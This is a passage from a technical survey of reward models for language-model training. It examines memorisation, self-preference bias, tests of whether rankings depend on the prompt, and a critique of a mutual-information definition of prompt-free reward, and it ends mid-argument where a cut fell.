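A network has another way to deal with exceptions, which is to remember them one by one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model many times on different parts of a dataset. For each pair, they define counterfactual memorisation as

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{trained on}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{held out}\right].$$

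If a pair's average probability is 0.95 when the model has trained on it and 0.90 when it has not, the pair scores the difference, 0.05. The score is low because the model could learn the answer from other pairs. A pair with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 scores 0.60, because the model gets it right only after training on it.

They trained 25 models on each of two datasets, leaving each user's pairs out of the training data for five of the 25. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, and a single language model wrote all the responses. The reward models had 1 billion parameters and trained for three passes over the data. Their accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after the first pass, so they probably memorised more than a typical reward model would.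 A smaller experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features that predicted these probabilities, using 84 measures of each response and information about the users and models. They found associations, which don't prove that a feature causes memorisation. The individual scores are also noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

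The models did very well on training pairs where a PRISM user had rated one answer far above the other, but a wide difference in ratings hardly helped on held-out pairs. A model that had learned why people strongly prefer some answers should recognise such cases in new pairs too. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because an ideal model would learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorise only the difficult ones. The PRISM training loss included the difference in ratings, which may have produced some of this pattern. But a similar pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include the difference and the researchers had to estimate it from the choices of several people who saw the same prompt.

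In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models' input did not include the names, so they must have picked up each model's style. This preference is partly reasonable, because the reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, and better models write better answers on average. It fails when a weaker model gives the better answer to a particular prompt. The reward models did somewhat worse on such pairs if they had trained on them, and much worse if they had not. They also did poorly when the same language model had written both responses, so that style could not help.

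Pairs needed little memorisation when the chosen response was longer or more complex, but a lot when it was shorter or simpler. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised group featured very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models seem to have kept the general rule that longer is better and fitted the interaction $i(x,y)$ one pair at a time, rather than learning which prompts call for a single word. Fitting pairs individually lowers the training loss, but the model remains just as likely to prefer the longer response on a new prompt that calls for a short one.

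The models readily generalised to pairs in which the chosen response complied with the user's request and the rejected one did not, but they had to memorise pairs in which the chosen response was a refusal. As with length, the right choice depends on the prompt, because a model should refuse a dangerous request but not a harmless one.

Some of the memorised features lie outside the responses. In Community Alignment, the models did badly on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no notable difference in these users' English or the topics they raised, but nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment. The models had apparently learned something about that round from its prompts and choices that would not help on data from elsewhere.

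### A preference for the base model's own writing

Reward models may have some response-only preferences before they are trained on any labels. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and scored them with reward models built on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families. Some of the eight wrote better answers than others, so a high score could simply reflect better writing. They therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same texts. Reward models from each family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did, a statistically significant difference.

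The training data also contributed. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include responses written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork collection did. But when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models with the same training data, the preference for the base model's own family remained, so balancing or cleaning the labels would not be enough to remove it.

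Fein and colleagues measured a related effect on a continuous scale. For 4,800 responses, they calculated how much more probable each text was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The absolute correlation averaged only about 0.1 across ten language models for each of five reward models. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so a reward model can penalise a style as well as favour it. These probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they don't measure style alone. Fein and colleagues suggest that such a bias may partly explain why reinforcement learning works better when the policy and the reward model share a base model, because the policy would already write in a style that earns extra reward.

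## Testing whether a reward model uses the prompt

Researchers test whether a reward model uses the prompt by changing part of its input and recording what happens to the score. What they hold fixed determines which part of the score they measure. If they keep the response and replace its prompt, the prompt-free reward $c(y)$ cancels, as it did in Demir and colleagues' test with demographic cues, so any change in the score means that the model takes the prompt into account. But some of the change may come from $a(x)$, which never affects which response wins. A test of ranking has to keep both responses and replace only the prompt. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the gap between the two responses under prompt $x$, and $x'$ for the replacement prompt. Then

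$$\Delta r(x)-\Delta r(x') = \left[i(x,y^+)-i(x,y^-)\right] - \left[i(x',y^+)-i(x',y^-)\right],$$

and only the interaction is left. A large change here shows that the ranking depends on the prompt, though it may depend on it in the wrong way, as it does in a sycophantic model. To judge that, the tester has to know which response should win under $x'$, and few published tests supply that knowledge.

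### Training without the prompt

The oldest approach trains a model on only part of the input. It comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the large SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and their writing varied with the label. They often used words like "nobody" in contradictions, and they wrote longer sentences when the hypothesis was meant to neither follow from the premise nor contradict it.

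Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model that saw only the hypothesis, without the premise, on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published result using the premise was 80.6%. They add that a good score without the premise is not always a fault, because it may partly reflect real knowledge about the world. Likewise, it is not always a fault for a reward model to give garbled text a low score whatever the prompt. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues to the label in data written by language models, which also write many of the responses in preference datasets.

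A baseline of this kind shows how well a model could do on the dataset without the premise, but not whether a model that receives the premise uses it. Gururangan and colleagues checked this by dividing the SNLI test set into examples that their baseline classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. That model had therefore learned something the classifier had missed, most likely from the premise, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its inference ability.

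The equivalent for reward models would be to train on pairs of responses with the prompts deleted, then compare the accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on a standard text preference dataset, although it would take no more compute than an ordinary training run. Always picking the longer response gives a rough lower bound on the accuracy to expect. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, this rule was 6 to 17 percentage points less accurate than reward models given both the prompt and the response. A model trained on responses alone would probably score somewhere between the two, but it is unknown where.

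The closest substitute uses a video in place of the text prompt. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a clip and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the descriptions alone, scored 66.5 on a measure where guessing gets about 50. A similar model that also received video frames and sound scored 66.8. A formula that used only the length of each description and which system had written it scored 65.8. Every pair came from two different systems, and their styles are so distinct that a word-based classifier can identify which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time. A model can therefore score well without the video by learning which systems' descriptions people usually prefer.

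The video helped somewhat on pairs where the usual loser had won, raising the score from 20.4 to 27.5, but that is still far worse than guessing. Each label came from a single annotator, so noise may hide some of the video's value. A model of this size may also be much better at reading a question than at reading faces, so the result is only weak evidence about text prompts.

### Deleting or swapping the question

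A tester can delete the prompt when scoring responses with a trained reward model and see what changes. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with four reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labelled right or wrong to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so the results are not direct evidence about Bradley-Terry training on preference pairs.

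They first measured how much each edit changed a solution's score, using 32 solutions per question and the smallest of the four models. They plot the results without giving averages. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Attaching a question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K.

They then used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the selected solutions on four mathematics benchmarks. The two Skywork models were used to select from 16 solutions by a strong policy, and the two Llama models from 8 by a weak one. The outcome model scores a solution as a whole, while the process model scores it step by step.

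| Reward model | No selection | Question kept | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little. The deletion results support the first claim, since the models kept between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection without the question. But the Llama outcome model lost 3 points of its 10.4-point gain, which is not negligible. Deleting the question may also remove less information than it appears to, because a worked solution often repeats the numbers and states what is to be found. A model could infer much of the problem from the solution and check the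 solution against it.

Swapping the questions made selection with the Llama models slightly worse than no selection at all, which is evidence that these models use the question. A careful reward model should behave roughly this way. Every candidate now solves a different problem from the one in the prompt, so all of them are wrong and the model has no good reason to prefer any of them. The smaller Skywork model did worst by this standard, since it kept about half of its small gain and so was still judging the solutions on their own. The strong effect of altered numbers also suggests that the models compare the solution with the question.

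### Borrowed prompts and the reward gap

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on preference pairs from two of its training datasets. They computed each pair's reward gap under its own prompt and then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under the random prompts stayed centred on their original values. If a pair's own prompt had been responsible for most of its gap, the average under other prompts should have moved towards zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gap depends mainly on the responses, and that the model may rank the same responses wrongly when a new prompt calls for the opposite order.

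This seems hard to reconcile with a result from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who used seven public reward models to score each response under its own prompt and four random ones. Responses scored highest under their own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, where chance is 20%. When they replaced each response with a stock reply thanking the user for the question, the original prompt gave the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time, so its earlier advantage came from the match between prompt and response, not from $a(x)$.

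The two results are compatible because a bonus that both responses earn for matching their prompt cancels in the reward gap. Suppose the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one 3, and each loses 4 points when paired with a different prompt. The scores fall to 1 and −1, but the gap is still 2. It is unclear whether this explains the result for QRM-Llama3-8B, since that model was not among the seven.

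There are other reasons to be cautious about the test on QRM-Llama3-8B. It covers only one model, on pairs that the model had already seen in training and may partly have memorised. The average can also stay the same even if the ranking reverses on some individual prompts. Changing the prompt can also have a large effect on other models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports results for five of them on items from a test of moral judgement. Their accuracy ranged from 0.417 to 0.585 when the prompt was always the same yes/no question, and from 0.693 to 0.787 when it was an instruction that fitted the task. Accuracy would not have improved like this if the models' gaps depended only on the responses.

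### The trouble with an irrelevant prompt

The more serious objection is that nobody knows what the reward gap between two responses should be under a borrowed prompt. For example, a tester might attach an accurate and a muddled explanation of how vaccines work to the prompt "How do I boil an egg?" The gap should perhaps be zero because both are useless to this user, or stay the same because only one is true. Or the shorter one might deserve the higher reward because it wastes less of the user's time. No annotator has been asked, so an unchanged gap is not in itself a mistake. It could come from a preference for longer text or from a reasonable preference for true statements.

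The input is also unlike anything in ordinary training data, where each response at least attempts to answer its prompt. How a network scores an unfamiliar pairing of prompt and response may reveal little about how it scores a normal one. Two hypothetical reward models show that the test can either overstate or understate how much a model uses the prompt.

Model C uses the prompt as Model B did, scoring the long explanation of vaccines 2 higher than the short one unless the user asks for one sentence. When neither response is relevant to the prompt, a general preference for longer text also gives the long one a score 2 higher. Nearly all random prompts are irrelevant to both responses, so the average gap stays close to 2, and the test makes the whole preference look independent of the prompt.

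Model D ranks on-topic answers only by length and gives every off-topic response the same very low score. Under an irrelevant prompt, both responses get that low score, so the gap between them drops to zero. D therefore appears to depend heavily on the prompt in the random-prompt test, although the prompt never affects which of two on-topic answers it scores higher.

The objection also applies to the decomposition that Mao and colleagues propose, because it too scores responses under borrowed prompts. To tell Model C from Model D, we need prompts that both responses could plausibly answer, and we must know which response is better for each prompt.

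### Similar prompts that need different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built such a test, called Contrast Instructions. Each example contains two similar prompts, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and the response that people preferred for each, $y_A$ and $y_B$. In one example, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the answer is cyan, magenta and yellow. The second asks the same about additive models, and the answer is red, green and blue. Both answers are true, fluent and about equally long, so the reward model has to use the prompt to choose correctly between them.

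They drew the examples from four existing datasets, covering questions from the Stack Exchange forums, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. To find prompts that were close but not equivalent, they compared numerical representations of the prompts and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means that the representations point the same way. They then calculated two scores. Response consistency is the share of examples in which the right response beats the other one under the same prompt:

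$$C_{\text{res}} = \Pr\left[r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_A,y_B)\right].$$

Instruction consistency is the share in which a response scores higher under its own prompt than under the similar one:

$$C_{\text{ins}} = \Pr\left[r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_B,y_A)\right].$$

The first measure is the better test of ranking. A model that ignores the prompt prefers the same response under $x_A$ and $x_B$, so it ranks the responses correctly for one prompt and incorrectly for the other. If the label A is assigned arbitrarily, such a model scores 50% on average, however well it judges the general quality of responses. The second measure also depends on $a(x)$, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. A low $C_{\text{ins}}$ is therefore weaker evidence against the model, and Shen and colleagues expected it to be lower than the first measure.

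They trained reward models from the language model LLaMA-7B on each of the four datasets. The results are percentages averaged over the datasets. The last column gives accuracy on the ordinary test pairs from the same data.

| | $C_{\text{res}}$ | $C_{\text{ins}}$ | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| With two general-purpose remedies | 57.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 |
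| Trained on examples in the test's format | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 | – |

The standard models ranked three quarters of ordinary pairs correctly, but did barely better than chance when the correct ranking depended on the prompt. The remedies were to replace some training responses with versions containing synonyms and to average each score with those of very similar training examples. Training on contrasting prompts helped much more than these remedies, raising $C_{\text{res}}$ by more than 10 points. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 1 point, so a developer who checked only that would hardly have noticed the difference.

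The human figures are approximate because they come from the majority vote of three of the authors on 100 examples. They also suggest that nearly a fifth of the examples have no clear winner or a wrong label.

A downstream test of this difference compared two policies on questions from Stack Exchange, one trained with a standard reward model and the other with a reward model trained on contrasting prompts. Human raters gave the second policy 57.8% for usefulness, against 50.9% for the first. Relevance was about 92% for both, and factual accuracy hardly differed. The standard reward model was therefore enough to keep answers on topic, while the other model's greater use of the prompt led to answers that addressed the user's question more directly.

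These reward models are now outdated. In 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a comparison similar to instruction consistency, scoring each response under prompts that asked for something else on a related task. Scores fell by an average of 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations across seven reward models, so the newer models do distinguish similar prompts. For two of the seven, the stock reply also scored higher under the original prompt more often than expected by chance, so part of their drop came from $a(x)$.

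### A prompt for every response

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, start with several good responses and, for each one, write a prompt that it answers better than the others do, whereas tests are usually built by looking for the best response to a given prompt. They took 1,097 prompts on general chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had a pool of seven language models write four responses to each. The responses differ in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and how tightly organised they are. A language model then compared the four and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one response is terse and highly formal, and its prompt asks for a precise legal definition. Another is casual and long, and its prompt asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

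All four responses are on topic under all four prompts, so the objection to borrowed prompts does not apply. Zhou and Li also checked the mathematical answers and ran the code, so that a correct answer would not be compared with an incorrect one. A model that ignores the prompt does no better than chance, because it always ranks the four responses in the same order. For any two responses, that order is right under one prompt and wrong under the other, so the model's pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%. Its top-ranked response is the right choice for one of the four prompts, so it picks the best of four 25% of the time.

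Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods. Three of the reward models were also in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment with random prompts, so their results can be set side by side:

| | Own prompt beats four random prompts | RMGAP, pairs | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that ignores the prompt | – | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
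| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 62.7% | 39.3% |

The first two models almost always detect when a response belongs to a different prompt. When both responses in a pair are relevant and the prompt only determines which is more suitable, they rank about a third of pairs incorrectly. These models therefore use the prompt, but they are far better at recognising its subject than at determining what kind of answer the user wants.

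The 70% also limits how often the prompt changes the ranking. Take two responses and the two prompts they were written for. If the model prefers the right response under both prompts, it has switched its choice correctly. If it is right under only one, it has preferred the same response both times. With an average of 70%, the model is right under both prompts 40 percentage points more often than it is wrong under both. The best reward model therefore switches correctly for 40% to 70% of such pairs, and it may prefer the same response under both prompts for up to 60%.

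Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and measured how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time. High consistency alone doesn't show that a model uses the prompt, since a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%. Two policies trained with direct preference optimisation, whose own probabilities can serve as a reward, were about as consistent (56% and 59%) but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model asked to rank the four responses, matched the Skywork model's accuracy, with 69.8% on pairs and 49.3% on best of four, but gave the same order under all three wordings only 16% of the time.

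Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and responses, and the response labelled correct for each prompt is the one a model wrote that prompt to match. Two other language models reviewed the items, and Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of them by hand, but errors in the test may still explain some of the gap between reward models' scores and 100%. RMGAP also concerns style, and its prompts describe the wanted style fairly openly. Users who want a short answer often don't ask for one, and a reward model would then have to infer that preference from the question.

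## Defining prompt-free reward with mutual information

The tests described so far show whether a ranking changes with the prompt, but not how much of a given reward gap comes from the responses alone and how much comes from the prompt. Mao and colleagues propose a definition that separates these two amounts. On their conference poster, they explain the first as the preference the reward model would have between the responses if the prompt were unknown, and the second as what the prompt adds once it is known.

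They work with gaps between responses because the gap alone decides which response wins. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses in a pair, in either order, and $\Delta r(x)$ for the gap $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ under prompt $x$. The definition splits this gap into a sum:

$$\Delta r(x) = g + h(x).$$

Here $g$ is the prompt-free gap and $h(x)$ is the prompt-related gap. The equation alone doesn't determine either gap, so a definition has to specify one $g$ for each pair.

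### Why averaging the reward fails

Mao and colleagues reject the obvious way to compare two responses, which is to average each response's reward over the prompts it might have answered and subtract one average from the other. In their counterexample, $y_1$ has a reward of 1,000,000 under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while $y_2$ has a reward of 0 under those rare prompts and 1 under the rest. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, so $y_1$ is ahead by about 999. Yet $y_2$ has the higher reward under 99.9% of prompts and is surely the better response overall.

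They attribute the problem to the undetermined term $a(x)$, which can put rewards under different prompts on different scales. This matters when the two responses have different sets of possible prompts, but it doesn't explain the counterexample, where both averages run over the same prompts and any $a(x)$ cancels. The counterexample arises because large gaps dominate an average. A gap of a million counts 100,000 times as much as a gap of 10, although under the Bradley-Terry model both mean that $y_1$ wins practically every time.

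Averaging probabilities instead of rewards avoids both problems. A shift $a(x)$ cancels inside each gap before the averaging starts, and no gap, however large, can contribute a probability above 1. In the counterexample, the average probability of preferring $y_1$ is

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times \sigma(-1) \approx 0.27,$$

so $y_2$ is the overall favourite, as it should be.

### Four random labels

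The definition rests on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is. For a label that is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.72 bits for $q=0.8$, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about one quantity disappears when we learn another:

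$$\mathrm{MI}(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B),$$

where $H(A,B)$ is the entropy of the two taken together. It is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent.

Mao and colleagues use these quantities because the relation between the prompt-free part and the full reward depends on the data. If a response could have answered many different prompts, its full reward varies with the prompt, so the constant prompt-free part can't match it closely. If only one prompt could have led to the response, the two may be almost the same. Mao and colleagues therefore treat a prompt and its two responses as random draws from the dataset. Each version of the reward then produces a random preference label, which is 1 if $y_1$ wins and 0 if $y_2$ wins.

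| Label | Probability that $y_1$ wins |
|---|---|
| Full label $W$ | $\sigma(\Delta r(x))$ |
| Averaged label $\tilde W$ | the average of $\sigma(\Delta r(x))$ over prompts |
| Prompt-free label $\tilde Z$ | $\sigma(g)$ |
| Prompt-related label $Z$ | $\sigma(h(x))$ |

The second row averages over $P(x \mid y_1,y_2)$, the distribution of prompts that could have led to these two responses. This includes prompts for which $y_1$ is the worse answer, because an overall preference depends on those too. Once the prompt and the responses are fixed, the labels are drawn independently at random.

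### Two conditions and a useless solution

A good split should satisfy two conditions:

$$\mathrm{MI}(Z;\tilde W) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(\tilde Z;\tilde W) = \mathrm{MI}(\tilde Z; W).$$

The equation on the left keeps response-only preference out of the prompt-related part. For example, suppose a dataset has two equally common pairs, and the averaged label favours $y_1$ with probability 0.8 for one pair and 0.2 for the other. If we set $g=0$ for both, so that the whole gap counts as prompt-related, $Z$ has the same two averages as $\tilde W$. The two labels agree 68% of the time, against 50% for independent fair coins, and their mutual information is about 0.10 bits. The condition fails because $Z$ still contains the response-only preference that should have gone into $g$.

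The equation on the right keeps information from the prompt out of the prompt-free part, $\tilde Z$. The full label $W$ depends on the prompt but the averaged label $\tilde W$ does not, so if $\tilde Z$ contained more information about $W$ than about $\tilde W$, the extra information could only have come from the prompt.

These conditions have a useless solution, in which $h(x)$ is $+\infty$ and $g$ is $-\infty$ for every prompt and pair. Then $Z$ is always 1 and $\tilde Z$ is always 0. A constant has zero mutual information with any variable, so every term in the two conditions is zero and both hold, even though the split doesn't reflect the reward model's preferences.

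Mao and colleagues rule this out by looking for the split with the largest entropy $H(Z)$ among those that satisfy the conditions. A label that is always 1 has an entropy of 0. This step also excludes less extreme cases, such as a choice of $g$ for which $Z$ favours $y_1$ with probability 0.9 in every pair. $Z$ would then be independent of $\tilde W$, but its entropy would be only 0.47 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which $Z$ reaches when it favours $y_1$ exactly half the time across the whole dataset.

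### What the two theorems prove

Solving this problem directly would be hard and might require training more reward models to represent the two parts. Two theorems reduce it to a simple calculation.

The first theorem states that if the prompt-free reward depends only on the response, the condition on $\tilde Z$ holds automatically. The proof compares how often each combination of labels occurs. Over the whole dataset, $W$ and $\tilde W$ are 1 equally often, because averaging over prompts early or late gives the same total. For a given pair of responses, $\sigma(g)$ is the same under every prompt, so it can move outside the average:

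$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(g)\,\sigma(\Delta r(x))\right] = \sigma(g)\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\Delta r(x))\right].$$

The left side is the probability that $\tilde Z$ and $W$ are both 1 for that pair, and the right side is the same probability for $\tilde Z$ and $\tilde W$. The equality also holds for the other three combinations of values, so $\tilde Z$ has the same mutual information with $W$ as with $\tilde W$. The theorem makes the calculation easier, but it also means that this condition can't be used to choose among response-only choices of $g$.

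The second theorem assumes that the rewards lie between some lowest value $r_{\min}$ and some highest value $r_{\max}$. It states that there is always a split in which, for every pair of responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(h(x))\right] = \tfrac12,$$

and that this split is optimal. In other words, once we take away the prompt-free gap, neither response is favoured on average over the prompts.

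To show that such a split exists, Mao and colleagues substitute $h(x) = \Delta r(x) - g$ and vary $g$. The average of $\sigma(\Delta r(x)-g)$ falls steadily as $g$ rises. At $g = r_{\min}-r_{\max}$, no gap can be smaller than $g$, so the average is at least one half. At $g = r_{\max}-r_{\min}$, no gap can be larger than $g$, so the average is at most one half. The average therefore equals one half for some $g$ in this range.

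The rest of the proof checks the remaining requirements. The averaged label $\tilde W$ depends only on which pair came up. In every pair, $Z$ favours $y_1$ half the time, so knowing the pair doesn't help to predict $Z$. The mutual information between $\tilde W$ and $Z$ is therefore zero. $Z$ is also 1 half the time overall, so it has the maximum entropy of 1 bit.

The definition thus comes down to a working rule. For each pair, find the $g$ that solves

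$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - g)\right] = \tfrac12.$$

The rule can be applied without computing mutual information. In the counterexample with the million-point reward, it gives $g \approx -0.998$, a preference of about 1 for $y_2$, whereas the average reward gave a preference of 999 for $y_1$.

The mutual-information definition also doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which biases to look for. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which came later, also uses information theory but targets identified biases such as response length. The drawback of the more general approach is that $g$ includes everything the responses contribute by themselves, so it doesn't separate a sensible preference for fluent text from a preference for padding.

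### Finding the gap by binary search

The average always falls as $g$ rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose rewards lie between −5 and 5, so $g$ must be between −10 and 10. Suppose also that the reward gap is 3 under the pair's own prompt and −1 under one borrowed prompt, and that each prompt has a weight of one half.

The search starts at the midpoint, $g=0$. The average of $\sigma(3)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.61. This is above one half, so $g$ must be higher, and the interval shrinks to 0 to 10. At $g=5$ the average is 0.06, so the interval shrinks to 0 to 5. The average is 0.33 at 2.5, 0.47 at 1.25, and 0.54 at 0.625. The search converges to $g=1$, where the remaining gaps are 2 and −2 and the two probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, average exactly one half. Eleven halvings narrow the interval to a width of 0.01.

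The solution $g$ is a kind of average of a pair's gaps. When the gaps are close together, $g$ is close to their weighted mean, because the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero. When the gaps are widely spread, $g$ behaves more like a weighted median, because the function flattens out far from zero, so moving an already distant gap further away hardly changes $g$. This is why the rare reward of a million barely moved it.

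Mao and colleagues stress that this requires no extra models, but it does require extra scoring. With $K$ prompts per pair, the reward model must score $2K$ combinations of prompt and response, where ordinary training scores two. The halving takes little compute because the scores stay the same throughout a search. But if the developer wants to track $g$ during training, the reward model must score the combinations again as its weights change.

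The rule also requires scores that are meaningful when a response is paired with a prompt it wasn't written for. Mao and colleagues therefore limit it to reward models that give a single score to each prompt-response pair. They exclude language models that read both responses together and pick one, because the choice may depend on the order of the responses. They also exclude the implicit reward of a policy trained with direct preference optimisation, which measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the model it started from. This probability ratio can be very unstable when the response was written for a different prompt.

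### How much the own prompt should count

The worked example gave both prompts the same weight. Other weights give very different splits of the same two gaps:

| Weight on the own prompt | Prompt-free gap $g$ | $h$ under the own prompt | $h$ under the borrowed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.52 | 3.52 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 2.52 | 0.48 | −3.52 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −4 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At a weight of 0.2, its prompt-free preference slightly favours $y_2$, and $y_1$ wins only because of the pair's own prompt. At a weight of 1, the prompt-free preference accounts for the whole reward gap.

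In theory, the weights are not a matter of choice, because the average runs over $P(x\mid y_1,y_2)$. Bayes' rule gives this distribution as

$$P(x\mid y_1,y_2) = \frac{P(x)\,P(y_1,y_2\mid x)}{P(y_1,y_2)}.$$

Mao and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling. They draw prompts from the dataset and weight each one by $P(y_1,y_2\mid x)$, the probability of getting these two responses from that prompt. If a language model generated the responses independently, this is the product of the model's probabilities for each successive token of each response, which a developer with access to the model can compute. The weights don't depend on the reward model, so the developer needs to compute them only once per dataset.

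With exact weights, almost all the weight would probably fall on the pair's own prompt. Suppose the two responses have 400 tokens between them, and each token is on average 10% less probable under a borrowed prompt. The borrowed prompt then has $0.9^{400}$, or about $5\times10^{-19}$, times the weight of the pair's own prompt. Even a million such prompts would have no noticeable effect. Only near-copies of the pair's own prompt could have comparable weight, unless the responses are short enough to fit many prompts, as "Yes" does. For most pairs of long answers, then, the exact calculation gives the last row of the table, where $h$ vanishes under the pair's own prompt.

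For datasets whose generation probabilities are unknown, Mao and colleagues fix the weights. The responses' own prompt is always included and gets weight $p$, and the other $K-1$ prompts, drawn from the dataset, get $(1-p)/(K-1)$ each. They call this an approximation, but by the calculation above, any $p$ well below 1 gives weights far from the distribution they are supposed to approximate. Choosing $p$ is better understood as deciding how much weight to give prompts that would never have produced these responses.

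They interpret $p=1$ as a pessimistic estimate. A single prompt gives no evidence that the preference would change under another, so the rule treats all of it as potentially prompt-free. This caution is defensible, but the estimate no longer measures how the reward model uses the prompt. The prompt-free gap then equals the reward gap, so a method that favours pairs with a small $g$ would only be favouring pairs with a small reward gap.

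The influence of $p$ is strong well before it reaches 1. Write $h_{\text{own}}$ for the prompt-related gap under the own prompt and $S$ for the average of $\sigma(h(x))$ over the borrowed prompts. The rule requires

$$p\,\sigma(h_{\text{own}}) + (1-p)\,S = \tfrac12.$$

Since $S$ lies between 0 and 1, it follows for any $p$ above one half that

$$|h_{\text{own}}| \le \log\frac{1}{2p-1}.$$

At $p=0.8$ the limit is 0.51, and at $p=0.9$ it is 0.22. If a reward model favours $y_1$ by 100 under the own prompt and $y_2$ by 100 under every borrowed one, its preference depends entirely on the prompt. Yet at $p=0.8$ the rule counts 99.49 of the 100 points under the own prompt as prompt-free. There is no such limit when $p$ is one half or below, but if $p$ is very small, the own prompt has little effect on $g$, which mostly reflects the borrowed prompts.

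It therefore matters which values Mao and colleagues used, but they do not appear to report either $p$ or $K$. The only settings they list as specific to their method are a clustering technique and the weight of a moving average, both part of the training procedure. They trained on ready-made public datasets, so they presumably used the fixed weights. The printed formula for those weights also does not subtract $g$ from the gaps under borrowed prompts. This is apparently a slip, since their pseudocode subtracts it from every gap. They planned to release their code but had not done so when they published the paper, so anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to guess at several details.

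The definition also has the problem of irrelevant prompts when the borrowed prompts are random. The hypothetical Model C, which favours the long explanation of vaccines unless the user asks for one sentence, has a gap of 2 under an open request and under every irrelevant prompt. The rule gives $g=2$ and $h=0$, although the model does use the prompt. Model D, which ranks on-topic answers only by length, has a gap of 2 under the own prompt and 0 under borrowed ones. At $p=0.5$ the rule gives $g=1$ and $h_{\text{own}}=1$, so half of the model's preference for length counts as prompt-related.

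### More than one optimum

Mao and colleagues describe their split as "the optimal solution" to the information-theoretic problem. It is an optimal solution, but there are others. Take four equally likely pairs, and compare the split given by the rule with an alternative:

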